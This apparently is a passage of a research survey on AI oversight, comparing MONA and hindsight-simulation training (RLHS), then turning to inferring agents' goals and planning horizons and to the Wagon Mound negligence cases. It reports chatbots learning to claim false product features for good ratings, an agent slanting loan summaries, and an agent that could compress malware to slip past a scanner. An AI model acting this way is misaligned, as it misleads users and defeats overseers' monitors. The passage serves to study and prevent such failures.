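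### Advice for the systems of early 2025

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered those agents too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify the lost performance. They advised developers instead to watch for reward hacking and correct the reward when it appeared.

However, they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training. Suppose an agent meant to earn money learns to email malicious software, and a scanner detects the code. If training penalises each alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the code unless the overseer thought compression was useful.

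They would make an exception where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and developers do not trust their monitor to detect them all. They also expect MONA to become more important once people can no longer detect or correct some serious hacks, especially if models become able to copy themselves. The side effects in OSWorld 2.0 suggest that more capable agents can do more damage, but the researchers who ran that benchmark could detect those effects. The early 2025 advice depends on developers still being able to detect such effects.

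## Asking evaluators after a simulated outcome

An overseer who approves an action in advance has to forecast its consequences, and an agent that talks to the overseer can influence that forecast. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People rate or compare a chatbot's replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People who judge the replies right after a conversation have to guess how the chatbot's advice will turn out.

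*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot's table of features didn't list the resolution of the cheapest model. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that this model had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. Such a claim earns a good rating because it raises the customer's expectations, and the customer gives the rating before any disappointment.

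In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small language model, Llama-3-8B, made such claims. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it still tracked the facts but no longer reported them reliably.

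Real users also sometimes approve of advice that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote that they regretted sending them. The researchers could examine only single conversations, so they rarely observed the outcome, and they note that some people may want to defer to an adviser.

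*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical analysis, attributes flattery to people's preferences rather than to errors in modelling them. If so, modelling the same ratings more accurately will not help, but asking for the ratings at a different time might.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. Both measure how well things will go for the person, given what she does next, but they use different sources for the facts about the world.

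- The foresight value is the utility that the person expects, given her own beliefs after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is her average utility when a world model, a program that simulates what happens, supplies the facts.

The conversation affects both values by changing what the person does. It also affects the foresight value by changing what she believes about the world.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. Buying one is worth 1, buying a television that isn't 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The cheapest television has a 30% chance of being 8K. If the chatbot says it is 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but with an accurate simulator the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight value therefore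 teaches the chatbot to say the television is 8K, while training on hindsight value teaches it to admit that it doesn't know.

This works even with an inaccurate simulator, as long as nothing the chatbot tells the customer can raise the simulator's estimate. If the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 40%, for example, the false claim still scores only −0.20. When the simulator is a language model, designers can keep the chatbot from influencing the estimate by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise, the false claim could mislead the simulator as easily as it could mislead the customer.

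An independent simulator can still make errors. If it put the chance at 60%, the false claim would score +0.20, and training would reward the chatbot for making it. The chatbot could learn to exploit this error even though it could not cause it.

The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots is off by at most

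γᴺ⁺¹R / (1 − γ),

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward for one step. For γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the bound is 19 at N = 0, which they equate with standard RLHF, about 11 at N = 10 and about 1.5 at N = 50. It covers only what happens after the simulation stops, so errors within the simulation come on top.

A rating based on one simulated outcome is ex post, so it can penalise sensible advice that happened to turn out badly. But the hindsight value averages over possible outcomes, so with enough training examples the chatbot learns to give advice that usually turns out well in the simulator. This is closer to an ex ante standard.

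### How the training works

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). In the shopping version, it works as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks chatbots from two shops about three products. The chatbots can see a table of features, but the customer cannot.
2. After each conversation, the customer reasons in writing and then buys one of the products or none.
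3. The world model reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
4. The customer chooses the better shop, taking both the conversations and the outcomes into account.
5. The training program makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that the customer preferred.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on standard feedback, which leaves out the third step. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model. Besides shopping, the researchers built settings for restaurant recommendations and online courses, each with 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 scenarios for testing.

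The measure of success was a "true utility" that training did not use. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer requires 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

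The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with customer ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO is a training method that learns directly from comparisons, whereas PPO here used a separate model that was first trained to predict them.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
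| PPO | Same, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. Hindsight feedback made average true utility positive, even when the small model simulated the outcomes less accurately, as the argument about imperfect simulators predicts. In the restaurant and course settings, standard feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

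The researchers also tested the shopping chatbots on unrelated questions. On one test of whether a model can recognise invented answers, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after standard training and 58% after hindsight training. On this test, hindsight training therefore helped mainly by avoiding the drop in accuracy that standard training caused.

### The study with 200 shoppers

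Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios with a requirement the product had to meet. Half used a chatbot trained on standard feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and about the price, and received answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

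| Measure | Standard feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a shop that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The other differences were too large to be due to chance. For the hindsight-trained chatbot, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no such relationship for the standard chatbot.

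This is good evidence that the hindsight-trained chatbot gave better advice to real people in this task. It is weaker evidence about using human evaluators in training, because no chatbot was trained on the participants' ratings. The participants also spent no money of their own, and the median participant finished in about five minutes.

### What the simulation leaves out

The outcome in these experiments is one fact about a single purchase, and the researchers' own table usually contains it. Other consequences take longer to develop. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, cites a user whose late-night chats with an assistant turned into days of continuous engagement while their sleep and eating deteriorated. A simulator would have to predict how a person changes over many conversations to catch such a case. Liang and colleagues acknowledge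 that one simple query may not capture long chains of causes.

Their chatbots were also small, and even the newer one dates from 2024. A more capable chatbot might give better advice from the start, but it might also find ways to earn good ratings that these models did not find.

One such way already appeared in the experiments. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. It had adjustable racks, so the customer saw no reason to complain. The researchers had revealed only how the chosen product turned out, which they call partial hindsight. Oracle hindsight, their term for revealing everything relevant, would have shown the customer the cheaper model, but few real customers get that information.

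Using a language model as the judge adds another uncertainty. To check the model's judgments, the researchers showed ten scenarios to 30 people each, and the majority's choice of shop matched the model's every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that language models playing students with a particular misconception tended to abandon it after any feedback, even feedback that didn't address it. Simulated customers may likewise react to advice differently from real ones. Human judges who know the outcome are prone to hindsight bias, which a later section covers.

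### Forecasts or outcomes?

In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues disagree with the RLHS approach. They count the flattery that RLHS is meant to reduce as single-step reward hacking. They argue that feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones, can reward multi-step hacks. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they argue that it is safer to combine forecasts with better oversight of single steps.

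Liang and colleagues' objection to forecasts also applies to MONA, which they do not discuss, because MONA leaves the agent an incentive to mislead the overseer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges this incentive but argues that short-sighted training still greatly reduces the opportunities for hacking.

The main evidence against outcome feedback is MONA's loan experiment, in which an agent slanted its summaries to influence a frozen model's decisions. The independence condition in RLHS would probably not have prevented this. It stops the chatbot from influencing the simulated facts, but the chatbot must still be able to influence the person's decision, or its advice would be useless. The slanted summaries led to decisions that scored well on the true facts because the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision,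 while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The fault was in the reward, which left out the rule against using nationality. An RLHS evaluator also reads the conversation and might have noticed the slant, but it was subtle.

The experiments on each side provide little evidence about the other side's main concern. The RLHS chatbot has no step after giving its advice in which to exploit what it has set up. In Camera Dropbox, approval was exact, so no agent could gain it by deception, and Heath did not test approval based on simulated outcomes.

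A fair comparison would need a task that allows both failures. Suppose a chatbot recommends a television and, after delivery, inspects it and writes a report for the customer. The chatbot could cheat in one step by inventing a feature. It could also cheat in two steps, by recommending a television with a fault that the customer would not notice and then leaving the fault out of its report. Researchers could train copies of the same chatbot in three ways:

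- on ratings given right after each step
- with MONA, using approval from a forecaster who cannot see the product table
- on ratings given after a simulated outcome, crediting the recommendation with the customer's final rating.

In the third case, the simulator would decide whether the television was faulty without reading the conversation, but the customer would learn about the fault only from the report. The researchers would then check every purchase against the facts. If Liang and colleagues are right, the MONA chatbot should invent more features than the one trained on outcomes. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, the chatbot trained on outcomes should more often recommend televisions whose faults it can conceal. The researchers should also vary how much the forecaster knows about televisions, because a forecaster who can check the chatbot's claims would remove much of the reason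 to use hindsight.

### Longer simulations and real delays

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates consequences for society instead of for one customer. A language model reads a question and a draft answer, then generates chains of events that might follow over days, months or years. It identifies groups the events would affect and describes their likely concerns. The model that wrote the draft uses this feedback to revise its answer, and is trained to prefer the revised version. When GPT-4o-mini both simulated the consequences and answered the questions, its answers won 99% of comparisons with a multi-agent debate method on one safety benchmark, but only 50% on another, where they lost 39% and tied the rest.

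Unlike the RLHS simulator, this one is given the answer whose consequences it predicts, so an answer that confidently describes its own benefits could lead to a more favourable simulation. The training limits this problem somewhat, because it favours revised answers over drafts and does not directly reward answers for favourable simulations.

Historical records can replace a simulator. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents act over weeks of replayed events and commit to predictions or alerts before they see the outcome. In one version, a program adds a note to the agent's memory after each simulated day, listing its past commitments, how they turned out, and figures such as the number of false alarms. Because the events have already happened, an agent's wording cannot affect them, but replay also leaves out how people would have responded to different advice.

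*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses records from small businesses, where running out of stock can lose customers much later. The researchers used four businesses for training and a fifth for development, and kept a sixth for a single final test. In early trials with an open model, adding formulas that correct sales figures for periods without stock, along with advice about wholesalers, raised returns by $959, give or take $332. Instructions can therefore supply some of what an agent might otherwise learn slowly from delayed outcomes.

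Asking evaluators explicitly about the longer term takes less work than simulating an outcome. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked advice twice, once by what the person seeking it would most want now and once by what would help more in the long run. This separates comfort from usefulness, but both rankings are still forecasts, so persuasive advice could influence either.

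Even a rating given long after a real outcome may mislead if the advice has changed what the person wants. RLHS treats the customer's preferences as fixed. A chatbot that persuaded her that sharpness doesn't matter could get a good rating for the wrong television, immediately and a year later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accounts for changing preferences by testing whether a person endorses the whole course of events, given the preferences she ends up with. It leaves open how to measure that endorsement, and a chatbot that had shaped those final preferences could still pass the test.

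## Telling a short-sighted agent from one with a bad goal

An overseer who waits for the outcome learns that an action turned out badly, but not why the agent took it. Suppose a delivery robot goes through a gate that locks behind it and ends up in a flooded cellar five steps later. The robot may want to deliver its parcel but look only two steps ahead. Or it may see the whole route and want to reach the cellar, because its designer rewarded the wrong thing. The path is the same in both cases, but a longer planning horizon would help the short-sighted robot and could make the one with the bad goal more effective at pursuing it.

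*Goal-directedness*, an online essay, argues that an explanation of an agent's behaviour should include the agent's limits as well as its goals. It gives the example of a wasp in a trap baited with sugar water. The wasp wants sugar but overestimates its chance of getting out. If an observer explains its behaviour by goals alone, "the wasp wants to be in the trap" fits better than "the wasp wants sugar". Similarly, a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent wants to win but can examine only a few positions. If the explanation leaves out that limit, the player seems to be trying to lose.

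### A test using Bayes' rule

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to compare explanations of the robot's behavior. She multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of that behavior if the explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the evaluator initially gives short sight and a bad goal a probability of 0.5 each, and props the gate open so that the robot can turn back. While the cellar is more than two steps away, the robot would approach it under either explanation, so watching it approach leaves both probabilities at 0.5.

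When the cellar comes within two steps, a short-sighted robot can see it. The evaluator thinks that the robot will then turn back with probability 0.9 if it is short-sighted and 0.1 if it has a bad goal. If it does turn back, the probability of short sight rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If it carries on, the probability falls to 0.1.

Tests should therefore vary how far away the consequence lies. With the gate set to lock again, the evaluator could place the cellar from one to six steps past the robot's last chance to turn back. A robot that wants to deliver its parcel will refuse to enter when it can see the cellar and enter when it can't, so the distance at which it switches estimates its horizon. A robot that wants to reach the cellar will enter whenever it can see it. Repeating the test only at five steps would not show which goal the robot has, however often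 it entered.

A robot that heavily discounts later rewards would also switch at some distance. To distinguish discounting from a short horizon, the evaluator can make the distant harm worse. A large enough harm will deter a robot that discounts, but not one whose horizon ends before the harm occurs.

The result also depends on the evaluator's estimates of 0.9 and 0.1. A robot that knew about the test might turn back to hide a bad goal. If that raised the 0.1 to 0.9, turning back would be no evidence either way. The list of explanations may be incomplete too. A robot that wrongly believed it could climb out of the cellar would enter at every distance, just as a robot with a bad goal would. To detect this false belief, the evaluator has to vary what the robot knows as well as the distance.

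### Inferring goals and limits together

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Many methods assume that the agent acts optimally apart from random slips, so they would treat someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit as simply wanting to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead applies Bayes' rule to many combinations of preferences, beliefs and planning habits at once.

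The agents that Evans and colleagues model may use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. This can make an agent change its mind as it moves. Suppose k = 1, and a walker values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. When the café is six steps away and the doughnut shop four, the café is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and the doughnut 6/5, or 1.2. She sets off for the café, and her route passes the shop. When the shop is one step away and the café three, the doughnut is worth 3 and the café 2.5, so she buys the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it fails to foresee this change and sophisticated if it does foresee it. A sophisticated agent may take a longer route to avoid temptation.

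Experiments compared the program's conclusions with people's. In one, 120 people who had evidence that the walker preferred the café and knew the area rated temptation as the best explanation, both when she gave in to it and when she took a detour to avoid it. In another, 71 people without this evidence wrote their own explanations. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation.

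In the last experiment, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed that she did. Without hyperbolic discounting, the program inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so it doesn't establish that most people would think she preferred the café, but it suggests that many people do more than count choices. Agreement with people is also an imperfect test, because people can misread each other. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives.

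### Choosing the horizon

The horizon an observer assumes can change the goal she infers. In the two-door example, suppose she doesn't know the value x of the reward at the end of the corridor. The agent goes left and collects 3. If she assumes it looks three steps ahead, she concludes that x is at most 3. If she assumes it looks two steps ahead, she can infer nothing about x from its choice. An observer who assumes too long a horizon will therefore mistake short sight for a lack of interest in the distant reward.

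One solution is to infer the agent's planning horizon along with its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites work in which Evans and his coauthors infer short-sighted planning together with preferences, and Hula and colleagues infer how far ahead players plan in simple economic games. This works only if the observer sees choices where agents with different horizons would act differently.

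A fixed cutoff is a poor model when the only reward lies beyond it. In the maze of doors, keys and gems, an agent that saw no gem within its horizon and assigned zero value to everything later would have no reason to prefer one key to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead give their model agent a random search budget. At the settings they used to generate imperfect runs, the agent examines about 40 states on average before it acts. A rough estimate of the distance to the gem guides the search, so even a short plan usually leads towards the goal.

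The observer's program starts with many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, and gives less weight to guesses that predict moves the agent doesn't make. In the run where the agent wasted its first key, all three gems were still possible goals when the agent picked up the key. The program ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the red gem's door, and settled on the blue gem when the agent unlocked the first door on the way to it. The program identified the correct goal even though the agent could no longer reach it.

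In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal in ten runs, six of which included detours or failures. The program's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumes the agent acts optimally apart from random slips. The researchers also tested the program on mazes that five people had navigated. Three-quarters of the way through a run, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time, whereas guessing would give 33%.

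However, the program's list of possible goals contained only the three gems. If an agent had wanted to waste the key, the program would still have identified a gem as its goal. An evaluator who suspects a bad goal has to include it in the list.

### How far ahead people look

Knowing how far ahead an agent usually looks gives an evaluator a better basis for her estimates. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured this for people playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

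The researchers modelled each player as a program that scores positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and searches the most promising moves first. The program sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. They fitted its settings to each player's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the line of best moves in the resulting search. In games between 40 people, the fitted programs correctly predicted about 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. In a separate experiment with ten players, the program tended to search the squares the players looked at, which is evidence that the model captures some of how people think.

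Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo rating scale. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

The best-fitting depth was four to six moves, counting both sides. van Opheusden and colleagues warn that a player may not have an equally definite plan for each of those moves. The estimate is higher than players' own accounts suggest, and the program often keeps searching after further search has stopped changing its choice. The evidence that depth increases with practice is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact depth.

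People look less far ahead in unfamiliar games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of which were new to the participants. When 238 people predicted who would win games they had not yet played, a model that looked at most one step ahead accounted for 81% of the variation in their predictions. A model that searched about five steps ahead and scored positions in a more sophisticated way accounted for 65%. The one-step model also generally matched how people played the games for the first time.

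People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in puzzles that required between one and eight steps of planning. At each level, a planner with the minimum required depth best matched most of their initial attempts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a person's planning horizon on an easy task will be the same on a hard one.

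### How far ahead language models look

Language models can write out their lookahead, which seems to make it easier to measure. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees of the moves considered. The deepest line in each tree averaged 1.78 plies, with model averages from 1 to 3.48. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but after accounting for this, the researchers found no effect of depth on winning.

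They then tested whether the deeper lines influenced the language models' choices. One statistical model worked back from the ends of the written lines by minimax, and another scored only the position right after each candidate move. The second, short-sighted model predicted moves better for every language model they could fit. On turns where only one of the two predicted correctly, the short-sighted model was right 1,236 times and the minimax model 512 times.

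In a more direct test, the researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in fewer than 5% of cases. Also restoring the paragraphs that looked further ahead made almost no difference.

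This is stronger evidence of greedy choice than the knowledge-graph experiments, where the researchers had built the agent to be greedy. It is still not conclusive, because a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. The study also covers only one game, and it excludes proprietary models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring the deeper lines may be sensible if the models predict later positions badly. That would fit the finding by Jiang and colleagues that a shorter horizon can work better when an agent's model of the world is poor.

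A model may also look ahead without writing anything down. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling*, using graphs in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model must name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target, so it has to trace the whole branch. A small network trained from scratch learned to trace three steps, GPT-4o learned to trace five after further training, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples. Language models trained on five-step graphs could trace up to eight steps, although training them directly on six, seven or eight steps failed. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a depth as reached if the model did detectably better than chance. Models trained to write out the steps solved graphs that required 20 steps, the most the researchers tried.

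*Planning depth* can therefore mean very different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| van Opheusden and colleagues | Depth of the search that best fits people's moves | 4 to 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Deepest line the model writes out | 1.78 on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Depth that best predicts the model's move | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Longest path the model traced without writing | 3 to 8, depending on the model |

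*Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), a study of a Vietnamese board game, counts the steps a model generates per move as its planning depth and reports more than 250 for some moves. This count measures how much the model writes. An evaluator who mistook it for how far ahead the model plans would wrongly rule out short sight and suspect a bad goal.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

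Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without assumptions about how an agent plans, no amount of observation can determine its goal. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer in their proof already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further tests cannot help. Suppose the robot refuses to enter when the cellar is within two steps and enters when it is further away. All of these combinations fit:

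| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To deliver the parcel | It looks two steps ahead and picks the best action |
| The exact opposite | It looks two steps ahead and picks the worst action |
| To do exactly what it does, with a reward of 1 each time | It takes the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | It follows a fixed list of actions |

The third combination fits any behaviour, so an observer can describe any agent as a greedy planner that always gets what it wants.

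Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the robot's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner. Any combination that fits can generate the robot's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last two combinations in the table need only that program and a short instruction such as "give a reward of 1 for this action", so they are always among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish the robot's goal from its opposite either.

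Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proof depends on a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

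### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Two assumptions about the robot together rule out the last three rows of the table and allow the evaluator to interpret the distance test. One is that the robot cares about outcomes, such as where the parcel ends up, and values them equally however far away they are. The other is that it picks actions that lead to better outcomes as far as it can see. These assumptions are plausible for a robot that plans by search, but less so for a language model whose training may have taught it habits that serve no single goal.

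An evaluator can also measure an agent's planning horizon on tasks where she knows the goal, and use that estimate on tasks where the goal is in doubt. This assumes that the agent plans the same way on both kinds of task. The gem puzzles suggest that this assumption is risky unless the tasks are equally demanding.

Choices made under uncertainty can also reveal an agent's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make a series of separate yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat patients who might not be ill. Borderline cases reveal more about how she weighs needless treatment against a missed illness than clear cases do, because almost any weighting leads to the same choice in a clear case. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can identify the weighting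 exactly even if the decision maker is not optimal. But these decisions have no later steps, so the result does not solve the problem of an unknown horizon.

An observer can also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. This works only if the observer correctly identifies what each part of the program represents.

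Researchers have begun to look for such plans in neural networks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes work by Jenner and colleagues, who found representations of the best moves up to three plies ahead in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. But the four-in-a-row models wrote out deeper lines that hardly affected their moves, so finding a plan in a model doesn't show that the model acts on it. To test the delivery robot, an evaluator could remove its prediction of the flooded cellar and check whether the robot still turns back. If it does, something other than foresight of the flood made it turn.

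## What an agent can be blamed for: the Wagon Mound cases

An evaluator who knows what an agent wanted and how far ahead it could look still has to decide whether to blame it for harm it failed to foresee. Courts make such decisions about people. In negligence law, a defendant is at fault if he took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in his position. Two judgments about the same oil spill in Sydney Harbour reached opposite conclusions about what a ship's engineers should have foreseen.

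### One spill, two judgments

In October 1951, the *Wagon Mound* was taking on fuel oil at a wharf in the harbour. The ship's engineers carelessly let a large quantity overflow into the water, and the ship sailed later that morning without anyone trying to disperse it. The oil collected around another wharf about 600 feet away, where a firm called Morts Dock was repairing ships.

The firm's manager saw the oil, feared a fire and stopped all welding. He consulted the manager of the wharf where the ship had refuelled, decided it was safe to resume, and told his workers not to let burning material fall into the water. Two days after the spill, molten metal apparently fell on cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The cotton ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf and two ships.

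Morts Dock sued Overseas Tankship, which had chartered the *Wagon Mound* and was responsible for her crew. The trial judge found that the company "could not reasonably be expected to have known" that furnace oil would burn on water. Morts Dock itself had argued that the oil must have been petrol, because it had caught fire.

The Australian courts still ruled for Morts Dock, because they followed *Polemis*, an English decision of 1921. In that case, dock workers carelessly knocked a board into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark, which ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The English court held that careless people must pay for all the direct consequences of their acts, even those nobody could have foreseen.

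On final appeal in London, the Privy Council rejected the *Polemis* rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961) and decided that the charterers did not have to pay for the fire. The judges observed that "after the event even a fool is wise" and held that a careless person is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

One of its arguments was that the old rule treated similar victims differently. Suppose a careless act causes an unforeseeable fire that harms both A and C, and also causes A some minor, foreseeable damage, such as oil on a slipway. Under the old rule, A could recover for the fire damage because of the oil, but C could not.

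The owners of the two damaged ships then sued the same company over the same fire. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966, reported 1967), the Privy Council held the company liable for £81,000.

### What changed

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Owner of the wharf | Owners of the ships |
| What the ship's officers should have known about fire | Nothing: they could not be expected to know that the oil would burn on water | It was possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances |
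| Cost of preventing it | Not considered | None |
| Result | Not liable | Liable |

The oil was equally flammable in both cases, but the evidence about what the ship's officers should have known was different. The Privy Council explained that Morts Dock had good reason not to prove that the fire was foreseeable. Its own manager had restarted the welding, so if it had proved that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, the defendant could have replied that the manager should have foreseen it too. In New South Wales at that time, a plaintiff who was partly at fault recovered nothing. The shipowners who sued in the second case did not have this problem.

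The finding in the second case did not clearly entitle the shipowners to win. The trial judge thought that such a remote risk was not "reasonably foreseeable", and rejected their claim in negligence. He relied partly on *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 case in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had reached that road about six times in 28 years, so the club could foresee that one might hit somebody, but the chance was tiny. The House of Lords decided that the club could reasonably ignore so small a risk.

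The Privy Council replied that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, and he should have stopped the discharge of oil at once because it was an offence and wasted money. The discharge must also have gone on for a long time, and a vigilant engineer would have noticed it early. A small risk was therefore enough to make the company liable, as long as it was real and not far-fetched.

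### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand had already expressed this comparison of risk and cost in symbols, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor, and six barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because the bargee who was supposed to look after her had been away for 21 hours. The *Anna C* sank with her cargo of flour.

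Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L.

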